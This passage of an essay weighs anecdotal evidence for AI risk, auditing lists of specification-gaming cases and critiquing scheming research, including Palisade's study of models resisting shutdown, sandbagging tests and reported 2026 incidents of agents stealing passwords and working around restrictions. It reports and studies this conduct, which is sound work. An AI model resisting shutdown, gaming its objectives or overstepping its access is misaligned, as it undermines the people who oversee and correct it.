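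Several of these complaints were about proposals for regulation. A 2023 report from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Models above the lower limit were already in use, including one that Meta had released for anyone to download. The writer considered the limit a mistake that contributed to the impression of false alarm, though it was not a failed prediction. People can propose regulating models at some level while thinking disaster at that level is unlikely, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Another complaint was that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that all models above the same lower limit risked human extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't confirm this but did not find it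 surprising. If true, it comes closest to what Roose described.

Some of the evidence for the charge consists of exaggerated stories. Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, as a system that people had called too dangerous to release. OpenAI was concerned about disinformation and similar misuse, not the end of the world. Sarah Guo, an investor on the same DealBook panel, said that people had expected everything "from trains to electricity" to end the world. The sympathetic writer searched for such predictions and found none. Victorian doctors had worried that the motion of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had, more reasonably, feared overhead electric wires after a series of fatal accidents. There is no sign that these exaggerations have reduced the sceptics' credibility, perhaps because audiences forgive exaggeration when it is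 reassuring, or because nobody checks.

The writer conceded that it would be fair to say the advocates had cried wolf if no AI capable of taking power from humanity appeared within about ten years. Until then, the writer wanted forecasters to emphasise their uncertainty. A commenter disagreed, arguing that overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical people, while the public and policymakers, who matter more now, respond to urgent language. Neither offered data on how those audiences react, and the disagreement can't be settled without it. The commenter's argument is about how confidently to state an opinion, and does not extend to stating as fact that a drone killed someone in a test.

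### Measuring the cost

A prominent error in climate science offers only limited evidence on whether a false claim damages credibility. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said in a report that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In January 2010 it acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. But someone had published more than a thousand hacked emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia two months before, and the Copenhagen climate summit had ended in disappointment in December. Any of these events could have reduced trust that winter, so polls taken before and after can't isolate the effect of the glacier error. Careful review is also the main reason to trust the IPCC, which isn't true of a conference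 speaker. An unreviewed claim in an IPCC report might do more harm than a tall story from a colonel, or less, because readers can check the rest of the report.

An experiment could isolate the effect for AI stories. Researchers would show participants a short talk by an advocate of AI regulation. Half would hear the drone story as an Air Force test, and half would hear the same story beginning with "suppose". Afterwards, half of each group would read a news report saying that the Air Force had never run such a test, and the others would read an unrelated article. Everyone would then rate how much they trusted the advocate. Participants who heard "suppose" and read the news report would know that no test took place, but they wouldn't have caught the advocate out. The cost of presenting the story as fact is then

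(drop in trust after the report, story told as fact) − (drop in trust after the report, story told as hypothetical).

The researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or a little over 3,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a credibility loss of one fifth of a standard deviation at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a loss half that size would take four times as many people.

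The researchers should also ask participants about a second advocate who never told the story, because people in AI safety fear that one person's mistake will damage everyone else's credibility. They should measure beforehand how participants feel about AI and the military. Shanahan's account suggests that people who distrust the Air Force will dismiss the denial, while Doctorow's essay suggests that people who distrust the AI industry will seize on it. Averaging the two groups could produce a result close to zero even if both reacted strongly.

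Ratings given a few minutes after a talk may not last, so the researchers would need to contact the same people again some weeks later. They could then offer each person a choice of articles, including one by the advocate, and count how many people in each group chose it.

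## Do the many documented cases make a doubtful one harmless?

A lecturer who learns that the tank story is a legend might think this doesn't matter. Researchers have documented dozens of cases of specification gaming, so the claim that it happens doesn't depend on any one example.

The arithmetic is on the lecturer's side. One version of the best-known list of cases has 62 entries. Suppose a very suspicious reader gives each entry only a 10 percent chance of being genuine. If the entries are independent, the probability that all of them are false is

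0.9^62 ≈ 0.0015,

or about 1 in 700. One more doubtful story hardly changes that number.

The same arithmetic is less kind to anyone who wants a list without mistakes. Suppose each entry is 95 percent likely to be accurate, which would be good going for stories gathered from papers, videos and conversations. The probability that all 62 are accurate is then

0.95^62 ≈ 0.04.

So a long list can prove beyond serious doubt that something happens and still almost certainly contain an error.

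The lecturer's argument also has a gap, because the other cases can replace a false one only if they support the same claim. The tank story is about a network that learned the wrong thing from its photographs, while most of the documented cases are about systems with the wrong objective. Hamilton's drone story is even harder to replace, since no entry on the list describes a system attacking the person who controls it. A speaker who picks the drone story over the boat story probably does so because it is more frightening, and sixty cases like the boat would not support the part that makes it frightening.

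### Getting the stories out of the bar

For a long time, much of the evidence for these cases was passed on by word of mouth. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) tried to correct this for digital evolution, a field in which researchers score a population of programs on some measure, copy the best with random changes, and repeat this over many generations. Researchers had swapped stories for years about programs that found absurd ways to score well. They also told these stories to sceptical biologists as evidence that evolution inside a computer is really creative, but Lehman and colleagues thought such arguments "lack teeth" when the stories come from oral tradition.

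Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists and received more than 90 submissions. Anyone whose story they accepted became a co-author, an idea they took from an earlier paper organised by Tim Taylor. The first version of their paper, from March 2018, had 27 anecdotes, and a later one had 32. They published the paper in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

Co-authorship helps because it attaches a name to each story, so anyone who made one up would be putting a falsehood into their own publication record. But it also rewards people for having a good story, and the organisers called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the events were already two decades old, such as a 1997 class tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One player won many games by moving extremely far away, which made its opponents' programs run out of memory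 and crash. People can misremember events after twenty years, as they can after the fifty in Fredkin's case, but here a reader who doubts a story at least knows whom to ask.

Of the 27 anecdotes in the collection, 11 are specification gaming, in which evolution exploited a badly chosen measure or a bug. In the other 16, evolution found a legitimate solution nobody had expected or reproduced something known from biology. Citing the paper for 27 cases of gaming therefore more than doubles the number. In one of the legitimate cases, a team asked for a six-legged robot's fastest walk at every possible amount of foot contact with the ground, and assumed that walking with no contact was impossible. The simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows, so it did what the team had asked for.

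Lehman and colleagues conclude that their many examples suggest surprise is common in their field. It may well be, but they asked people for surprises and did not ask how many projects went as planned. The survey they suggest, of how often researchers are surprised, would be the way to find out.

They also explain why so few of these stories had been published. Surprise is subjective, the bug usually had nothing to do with the research question, and researchers normally report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. Anyone tracing a story may therefore find that the project's published paper leaves out the incident that made the project famous.

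### Fifty loopholes

Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the 2020 article that mentions King Midas, gathered scattered examples of specification gaming into one list. She announced it in April 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, crediting Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others whose collections she had used. The list began with 30 examples. She also provided a form where anyone could submit more, and people had submitted another 20 through it by the time she looked back on the project. She estimated that the project had taken about ten hours, including time spent deciding whether each example was gaming or merely a surprise.

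Krakovna wanted many examples mainly because people who heard about a single case kept telling her that you can just close the loophole. In the boat race, for instance, you could give points for progress round the course. Any one loophole looks obvious once someone points it out, but it is much harder to look at fifty and believe you would have thought of them all.

This is a good reply to overconfidence, but the number of cases doesn't quite settle the matter, because the researchers closed many of these loopholes. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests. Asked to fix a faulty sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. Its users changed the tests or banned certain behaviour, and eventually got working repairs. An optimist could read Krakovna's list as fifty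 problems, many of them solved.

The better evidence comes from projects where closing one loophole opened another. Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them on how high their centre of gravity got, and some were tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them on how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung the bottom of the pole into the air without jumping. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but when the next result broke a different physical law, they ended the collaboration.

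Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, needed three attempts to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. At first, the system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then made the inputs random, but organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

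These projects suggest that people can often close loopholes but can't foresee the next one. That is tolerable when a failure wastes an afternoon, but in other settings it depends on how much harm the first failure would do. In tests on recent reasoning models, quick fixes applied while a model was running reduced the rate of gaming but didn't eliminate it.

The lecturer who shrugged is mostly right about this argument. One false example does it very little damage, because forty-nine loopholes support it about as well as fifty.

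### An audit of the list

One commenter on Krakovna's post thought such records were really valuable, "insofar as it's accurate". Krakovna made that easy to check, because each entry names an original source and usually the person who passed the example on. A copy in a code repository, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Somebody also posted a later copy under the rather confusing title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, with 69 entries running to 2023. Sorted by the kind of original source, they look like this:

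| Original source | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 44 | 49 |
| Laboratory's or developer's web page | 8 | 8 |
| Video or slides | 4 | 4 |
| News or magazine article | 3 | 4 |
| Online post or comment | 2 | 3 |
| Software bug report | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 62 | 69 |

Papers are the source of 71 percent of the entries in both copies, though someone else might classify a few entries differently, since some laboratory pages accompany a paper. The entries are also less independent than the total suggests. In the earlier copy, the 44 entries from papers come from only 35 papers, with Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures supplying three, and all 62 entries come from 52 sources. If each source is equally likely to be wholly right or wholly wrong about its cases, the suspicious reader's 1 in 700 becomes about 1 in 240, which still leaves the general claim well supported.

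Some individual entries look poorly sourced. The Roomba that learned to drive backwards, Doctorow's example of reward hacking, comes from a tweet by someone calling themselves Custard Smingleigh. The tweet is a plausible first-hand account, but the entry has no video or paper, and Krakovna credits it to a Tumblr blog. The entry is missing from the later copy, with no reason given.

Another entry concerns a program that was supposed to classify images but instead got the labels from the files' locations on the hard drive. The source is a 2013 comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. The case would be a very good example if somebody could produce the program.

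The "superweapons" entry has a different problem. In 2016 the gaming site Kotaku reported that computer-controlled characters in the space game Elite Dangerous had begun attacking players with impossibly powerful weapons. The entry quotes an explanation that a networking fault had let the characters merge the properties of different weapons. If that is right, the event was real, but it was an ordinary software bug affecting characters called "AI", and there is no sign that any system was pursuing a badly specified objective.

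A case cited to a weak source may still be well documented. Two entries about Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that invented its own rules of thumb, cite a 1984 magazine article. One describes how the program gained credit by listing itself as the author of valuable discoveries. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a specific page of a 1983 paper by Eurisko's creator, Doug Lenat, for the same behaviour, so anyone using the story can cite Lenat instead.

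Conversely, twelve entries name an earlier paper as the original source but credit Lehman and colleagues for the story. Sometimes the earlier paper mentions the problem, as Sims's did when he warned that creatures could gain speed by simply falling over. But given what Lehman and colleagues say about publishing habits, a reader can't count on finding it there. If it isn't there, their 2018 paper is the one to cite.

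The later copy also stretches the definition of specification gaming. It includes the Bing chatbot insisting that December 2022 was still in the future, and lists the faulty objective as producing the most likely next word. By that standard, almost any mistake by a language model would count, so the term wouldn't help much to explain this one.

### The dead astronauts

Branwen offers a long list of real examples to use in place of the tank story, but at least one entry should worry a careful reader. In that entry, a NASA program planning a Mars mission had to maximize the total days of human survival from the available food, water and electricity. It proposed killing two-thirds of the crew and keeping the survivor alive as long as possible. Branwen credits the story only to a username, iand675. Krakovna took at least part of the credit information for ten entries from Branwen, but her list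 of 62 does not include the astronaut story.

The story doesn't obviously make sense either. Suppose the mission has a crew of N and stores that would last one person S days, and that the base produces enough each day for a further r people. The stores last S/(N − r) days, so the total number of days lived by the crew is

N × S/(N − r).

If the base produces nothing, r is zero and the total is S whatever the size of the crew. With stores that would last one person 300 days, three people live 100 days each, so killing two of them would not raise the total. If the base can supply half of one person's needs, three people get 360 days between them, while a lone survivor gets 600, so killing two of them would raise the total. The story might be true, but whether it is coherent depends on how much the base could produce, which nobody has passed on.

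Alex Irpan handled the same difficulty better. Branwen quotes three stories that Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning, had heard from other researchers. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point above a table. The point was defined relative to the table, so the arm slammed into the table until the table fell over, which brought the point within reach. Irpan admitted that the accounts were second-hand and that he had seen no video, but wrote that "none of it sounds implausible to me".

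Krakovna's list includes none of the three, but it does include a case similar to the table story. A robot arm was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table and learned to move the table instead. The source is a bug report that a user named Chopra filed in 2018 against the public software containing the task. A bug report has less prestige than a paper, but it is arguably better evidence for this purpose because it identifies the exact environment and anyone can check it.

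### Errors that creep in after the documentation

A story with a good source can also be distorted in retelling. In the experiment behind the mushroom entry, simulated agents met a series of objects and had to learn which were safe to eat. Lehman and colleagues give an apple as an example of food and a mushroom as an example of poison. The two kinds of object always alternated, so the agents evolved to eat every other object regardless of what it was. The earlier copy of Krakovna's list instead describes neural networks that classify edible and poisonous mushrooms from images. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018), an article about the list, added that the result was an "unreliable model in the real world". The experiment took place only in simulation and probably used no photographs of mushrooms. A reader of the article could easily conclude that somebody had built a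 mushroom identifier that might have poisoned people.

The later copy of the list contains several errors of this kind. The superweapons entry has dropped the networking fault and now reads "AI exploited bug to craft overpowered weapons". An entry about simulated creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves now describes creatures that ate their own young, which come from a separate 1994 project.

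A worse change concerns a language model that OpenAI researchers trained on human ratings in 2019. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write obscenities. The later copy omits the reversed sign and gives the objective as maximising positive human feedback. A reader would conclude that rewarding a model for pleasing people made it obscene, when it was in effect rewarded for displeasing them. Whoever made the copy may have introduced these errors, so they don't necessarily reflect on Krakovna. But somebody preparing a talk could easily use the copy without noticing them.

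Some of the changes are improvements. The earlier copy describes a reimplementation of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever, and most readers would assume that it was playing Go. The later copy makes clear that the game was tic-tac-toe. The earlier copy also attributes a story about soccer robots vibrating against the ball to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The later copy makes clear that the paper was repeating a story from two other researchers, but it calls one of them, David Andre, "Andrew".

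Even two careful collections can disagree. Krakovna and Lehman and colleagues both describe a program that played the Atari game Q\*bert by repeatedly luring an enemy off a cliff and dying with it. Krakovna says the points for killing the enemy earn the program an extra life, while Lehman and colleagues say the game fails to count the death. Both cite the same 2018 paper, so somebody could settle this in a few minutes by reading it. The lesson is the same either way, but the disagreement shows why it helps to check the paper before explaining to an audience how the trick worked.

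### What one bad entry costs

Without the entries that rest on news articles and online comments, the earlier copy of the list would still have 57, and the case for specification gaming would be just as strong. But people also use the list so that they don't have to check examples themselves. One user said that before having the list, they often made up a plausible example on the spot when explaining AI risk. They were confident that it was typical but couldn't say that it had happened, and the uncertainty often detracted from the point. With the list, they could mention a case they knew was real and find the source if anyone wanted it.

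That is one person's recollection of some conversations, so it can't show how audiences react in general, but it does point to a problem that the lecturer's argument misses. The person didn't mention ever being caught out, but being unsure whether the example had happened was often enough to weaken the point. Other cases, however many there are, don't help much unless the speaker can name one.

It also shows why a bad entry does more harm to a list than to the conclusion the list supports. A user who finds that the superweapons were a networking fault must wonder about the entries they haven't checked. If they check each one, the list is still useful as a set of leads, but much less convenient. A hostile reader can present the worst entry as typical. The best defence is for the list's keeper to mark doubts openly. In an entry about a program that makes a key reappear in the game Montezuma's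 Revenge, Krakovna notes that this may be an intended feature.

When someone needs only one story, the abundance of documented cases makes it harder to excuse telling a doubtful one as fact. In 1998, Fraser could have argued that good examples were hard to find. A lecturer today can find a documented one in minutes, so a listener who learns that the story was doubtful can fairly ask why the lecturer chose to tell it as fact.

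### Real cases to tell instead

Dietterich's insect classifier is the obvious candidate to replace the tank story. Dietterich already knew the legend when his students photographed the insects one class at a time. He said he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book", even if the original was apocryphal, and concluded that you should always randomise, even when you don't know what you are controlling for. That an expert knew the tank story and made the mistake anyway weakens the case for it as a useful warning. One case doesn't show that the warning is useless, since we don't hear about the people who remembered it in time. But Dietterich's story is the better one to tell because it includes specific advice.

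His team caught the mistake by looking at what the classifier was using. A lecturer who wants the other half of the tank story, where a system does well and then fails on new pictures, can use a competition to identify fish from photographs taken on boats. In a 2017 account by Gidi Shperber, which Branwen cites, a standard network seemed to solve the problem almost immediately and then failed on the competition's validation pictures. Particular boats tended to catch particular fish, so the network could guess the fish by recognising the boat.

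Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, told the tank story as fact in a 2011 recording, but just before it he told a story that could replace it. A friend in Italy had trained a machine to tell the scores of Bach chorales from those of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to tell them apart. He isn't sure whether it was the left corner or the right, and he doesn't name the friend. But he was there and found the flaw himself, whereas he places the tank story only at "one of our research institutions".

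A popular alternative about skin cancer is less suitable. Hackaday mentions a program that judged a photographed skin lesion more likely to be malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Branwen lists this only as a possible case. The story comes from press coverage, not the researchers' paper. Dermatologists do measure the lesions that worry them, so the ruler may be a reasonable clue, and it is unclear whether using it would make the program worse in practice.

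The Roomba story closely resembles a case with a published source. In 2004 Peter Vamplew wrote about a Lego robot that could turn left, turn right or go forward, and was rewarded for staying on a track. It learned to move backwards along a straight section by alternating left and right turns instead of following the curve ahead. Vamplew submitted the example to Krakovna's list himself.

Robert Feldt's aircraft case can replace the story of the dead astronauts. In 1997 Feldt was evolving software to brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier, and programs scored better for putting less stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Almost at once, he got programs with nearly perfect scores. They braked so violently that the number for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. The lesson is a little different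 because the cause was a bug, not a forgotten rule against killing people. But the case still involves an optimiser recommending something terrible for the crew, and it has a named researcher and a paper.

Replacing the drone story is harder. It appeals because it shows a system getting round the humans restraining it, and Krakovna's cases come almost entirely from games, simulations and laboratories. When she looked back on the list, she noted that there was no real example yet of an agent taking control of the channel that delivers its reward. The closest was probably a program evolved by GenProg. It was supposed to match its output to the correct answers in a set of files, but it deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the test gave full marks to that program and all its competitors.

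Recent incidents come closer. In the July 2026 case that Schneier and Raghavan described, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents stole passwords and got into a live database while trying to solve problems engineers had set them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

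One of those actions can also be checked with someone outside the company. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anyone who doubts this can ask the police, while the tank story never had anyone to contact. The false tip is a good example of an unintended action on a real system. To use it as an example of specification gaming, a speaker would have to show which objective it satisfied.

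Neither company reported a system attacking the person in charge of it. Krakovna's list doesn't include a documented case of a system killing its operator either, so a speaker who wants to use that example will have to present it as hypothetical.

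## What can a single true case show?

A speaker who has found a well-documented case can still claim too much for it. Suppose two researchers test whether an AI model will lie to a customer. Anna runs the test once, and the model lies. Ben runs it a thousand times, and the model lies once. Both have proved equally well that the model can lie to a customer. But Ben's best estimate of how often it lies is 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.56 percent. Anna's best estimate is 100 percent, but it is very imprecise, because her interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent.

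A low rate can still be worrying. If Ben is right and the model talks to a million customers a day, it will tell about a thousand lies a day. But someone who hears only that "the model lied to a customer" can't tell whether the rate is closer to Anna's result or Ben's.

### The chimp who signed "water bird"

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, think research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) relies too much on stories of this kind. They compare the research to an earlier attempt to teach language to apes.

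In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in Washoe, an infant chimpanzee from the American space programme. They raised her much like a child and taught her sign language, and within a few years she had learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently combining two words to describe something new. A gorilla called Koko learned over a thousand signs, and in 1978 her trainer, Francine Patterson, announced that language was no longer unique to humans.

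The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimp named Nim Chimpsky. But Terrace documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and when he replayed the videos and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In the early 20th century, a horse called Clever Hans had likewise seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long but used only five different signs, mostly to ask for an orange. Terrace suggested that the apes had just learned to keep signing until they got a treat, and after he published, funders abandoned the field.

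The swan story was presumably true, and the people who told it had worked with Washoe themselves, so it would have passed every test that the tank story fails. But Washoe might have been naming the water and then the bird, or she might have made one apt pair by chance among thousands of signs. Finding out would have required a record of all the other pairs she made, and researchers at the time mostly wrote down the impressive ones.

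Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. Much of the best-known evidence is anecdotal, such as the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA. Many studies don't test a hypothesis against a control condition, meaning a comparison that leaves out the suspected cause. Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming, and they describe results in words like "pretending" that assume an intention. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The model may simply have been following instructions, as models tend to do.

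They also suspect that some results are alarming only because of the story around them. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down may waver between the two. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver in the same way without worrying anyone.

The comparison with apes holds for selection and for prompting, since a researcher's wording can cue a model much as a trainer's hands cued Nim. It holds less well in other ways. Researchers could not repeat Washoe's first encounter with a swan, but anyone with access to a model can run the same prompt a thousand times, and Summerfield and colleagues credit the field with high standards for releasing data and code. They also acknowledge that AI abilities, unlike those of chimps, are growing fast, so it can make sense to publish early results before running every control.

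Having a language is a general ability, so one lucky pair of signs can't establish it. But someone testing an AI model for safety may only want to know whether it ever does a certain thing, and a single true case can show that it does.

### When a study needs a control

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies, made roughly this point in his reply. He welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it. He wrote that anecdotes are acceptable as existence proofs as long as nobody reads more into them, but that claims about likelihood need controls and repeatable measurements. He didn't think it was always fair to blame researchers when journalists exaggerate, because it is hard to predict which detail of a long report the public will seize on.

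Hubinger argued that the need for controls depends on what a study is for. If researchers want to measure propensity, controls are essential, because it is trivially easy to make a model do almost anything by telling it to. If they want to measure capability, meaning what a model could do if it tried, one success may be enough if the behaviour is too sophisticated to happen by luck. For example, getting through a company's network defences once shows that a model can do it, but a single wrong answer may only be a mistake, and more evidence would be needed to call it skilful deception.

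Controls matter least in red-teaming, where testers look for any failure they can find. They are testing the claim that the model always behaves as its developer specified, and one counterexample refutes it. Hubinger classed Anthropic's blackmail tests as red-teaming, and objected to the suggestion that the company had admitted only in an appendix how contrived the tests were.

This answers part of the critique well, but how much people learn from a counterexample depends on whether they believed the claim it refutes. Few experts believe that any model always follows its specification, so most learn little from one more exception. Listeners who assume that an AI system is a tool and will simply do what its makers designed it to do may learn a lot from the same case.

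Readers also tend to treat a result from one of Hubinger's groups as if it belonged to another. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on research into human-like misbehaviour in AI, separates three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a given setting, functional evidence shows whether the behaviour reliably causes some harm in realistic use, and causal evidence shows why the model does it. Gupta and colleagues complain that people often mistake a behavioural result for a causal one, especially when the researchers have used a word like "deception".

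An experiment by Gupta and colleagues illustrates how much a control can matter. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples could make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on harmless examples that expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 percent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. If a study had trained a model only on harmful examples and found a rate of 6 percent, readers would probably have blamed the harm in the examples. The rates also depend on how the answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on which AI model judged them and how it treated borderline scores.

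### Searching until something turns up

A true case can also mislead when someone selects it because it supports a conclusion and leaves out the rest of the evidence. This is called filtered evidence.

Suppose a listener thinks that a model lies to customers either half the time or one time in a thousand. If Anna planned a single test and would have reported the result either way, then a lie is 500 times as likely under the higher rate, and the listener should update a great deal. Now suppose that Ben kept testing, up to a thousand times, and planned to speak only if he caught a lie. Under the higher rate he would almost certainly have a story to tell. Under the lower rate, his chance of having one is

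1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

His story favours the higher rate by a factor of only about 1.6. Anna and Ben could describe what they saw in the same words.

Researchers do search like this. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied models taking actions that people hadn't approved. The first versions of their tests typically produced no cases, so they had to change the tests until some appeared. They believe this practice is common in the field. They consider it acceptable for showing that a safeguard can fail, but warn that it can ruin any attempt to explain the failure.

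Suppose a model misbehaves 2 percent of the time however a researcher words the scenario. The researcher writes 20 versions, all of which threaten the model with replacement, and runs each 50 times. There is about an 80 percent chance that the model misbehaves in three or more runs of at least one version, a rate of 6 percent or higher. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat and tests again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2 percent, and the threat will seem to have tripled it.

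Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing their changes on randomly chosen models and randomly chosen versions of each scenario. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Models usually misbehaved more when their goals conflicted with people's or when they were instructed to pursue a goal. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that models calculate the consequences of misbehaving. But the researchers had still designed the scenarios to produce misbehaviour, and they don't know how far the results apply to ordinary use.

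Searching for examples is more awkward when the searchers also want to persuade. In the discussion under Palisade Research's fundraising post, one critic argued that an organisation that goes looking for persuasive results has a problem even if its conclusion is true and its results are real. Readers could reasonably wait for an independent replication. Another critic suspected that the staff kept altering an experiment until it looked scary and then published it.

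Staff members replied that they publish what is interesting or surprising, including results that weaken their case. They release transcripts and code so that others can check the results. One compared Palisade to researchers who suspect that cigarettes cause cancer. Anyone could guess what such researchers expect to find, but their work is sound if they report negative results and don't overstate positive ones. Another said they look for behaviour that current models can show, that bears on a step in the argument about AI takeover, and that will affect non-experts emotionally.

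The critics were right that releasing transcripts doesn't remove the filter. Readers can check that the model did what Palisade reported, but they can't tell which topics the staff never chose to investigate. The cigarette comparison is also less helpful than it looks. Cancer researchers count smokers and non-smokers, so their data could contradict their hypothesis. A search for one example can't fail as clearly, because if fifty prompts produce nothing, the next one still might. One commenter sympathetic to Palisade admitted that the opposite result would not have reassured people already worried about AI.

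Still, the staff's openness counts for something, and they agreed with the critics on the main point. One staff member expected that a determined search could produce almost any behaviour of a given complexity, so it was reasonable to doubt an existence proof without knowing how much searching went into it. Palisade's finding that some models resist being shut down had come from roughly the second thing the staff tried, but readers had no way of knowing that until a later draft of the paper. In that draft, the researchers explained that they had expected to find such behaviour, had also looked into self-replication and acquiring resources, and had found resistance to shutdown very easy to produce. They also pointed to a table of nearly all their experiments and described the few that were missing.

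Palisade was also open about selection in another project, a competition for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The organisers wanted "credible, compelling examples" that would raise awareness of AI risks. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the 295 submissions won awards. The team released the submissions, so readers can see which ones the judges passed over. They also printed in red any wording in the winning prompts that might have nudged the model. Nine out of 295 is not a rate of misbehaviour, because the judges were choosing good examples and each entrant may have tried many prompts before submitting one.

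Disclosure of this kind may be unusual. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), nine out of ten alignment papers stated their limitations or remaining uncertainty, but only one met the standard for complete reporting. Ten papers are far too few to characterise a field, and the 95 percent interval for the share with complete reporting runs from about 2 to 40 percent. But a paper can easily discuss its limitations well and still leave out how many prompts its researchers tried.

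### From a maths test to a catastrophe

Palisade's shutdown study is a good example of how far people can stretch a result, partly because it was much more than an anecdote. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment of its kind. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did so between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

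The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When they added that this instruction should take priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent.

The philosopher Thorstad divides the argument people build on such findings into three steps: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations; some future systems will therefore probably do so too, unless somebody intervenes; and some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad thinks few people would dispute the first two steps but finds little support for the third. Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test, it was one study of one task, and once the models had clear instructions, the problem was largely limited to Grok 4.

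The point about Grok 4 is weaker than the others. Without the explicit instruction, three models resisted nearly every time, so whether one model or three had the problem depends on which version of the test people quote. One model is also enough to support the modest claim that some leading systems resist. But Thorstad is right about the last step. More runs of the maths test wouldn't provide the missing evidence, which is about a different kind of situation.

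A follow-up by two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, narrowed the finding further. They told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave a reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace the model. A system trying to survive would be unlikely to behave this way. Palisade's staff said they had never claimed a survival motive and thought the models were mostly trying to finish the task.

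One critic accused Palisade of ignoring this follow-up, then apologised after learning that a later version of the study discussed it. Palisade staff also said that the follow-up's strongest wording had not eliminated resistance in some other models. The critic still had a point about the fundraising post, which repeated that models had disabled shutdown scripts when "explicitly instructed not to" and didn't mention the follow-up. Donors who read only the post would have got a simpler and more frightening account than readers of the paper.

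### What a speaker can do with one case

A speaker could use the shutdown study to explain how pursuing a task can conflict with obeying a person, although an invented example would do that just as well. The study is also enough to answer the claim that no AI system would ever keep working after being told to let itself be switched off. The speaker doesn't need the percentages for that, and it doesn't matter that the researchers went looking for the behaviour.

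With the full results, the speaker could also give rates for 13 models on one set of maths problems, under several wordings. Nobody can infer a rate for offices or power stations from those. Palisade Research says that behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, which reveal less than Palisade would like about when and why models act as they do.

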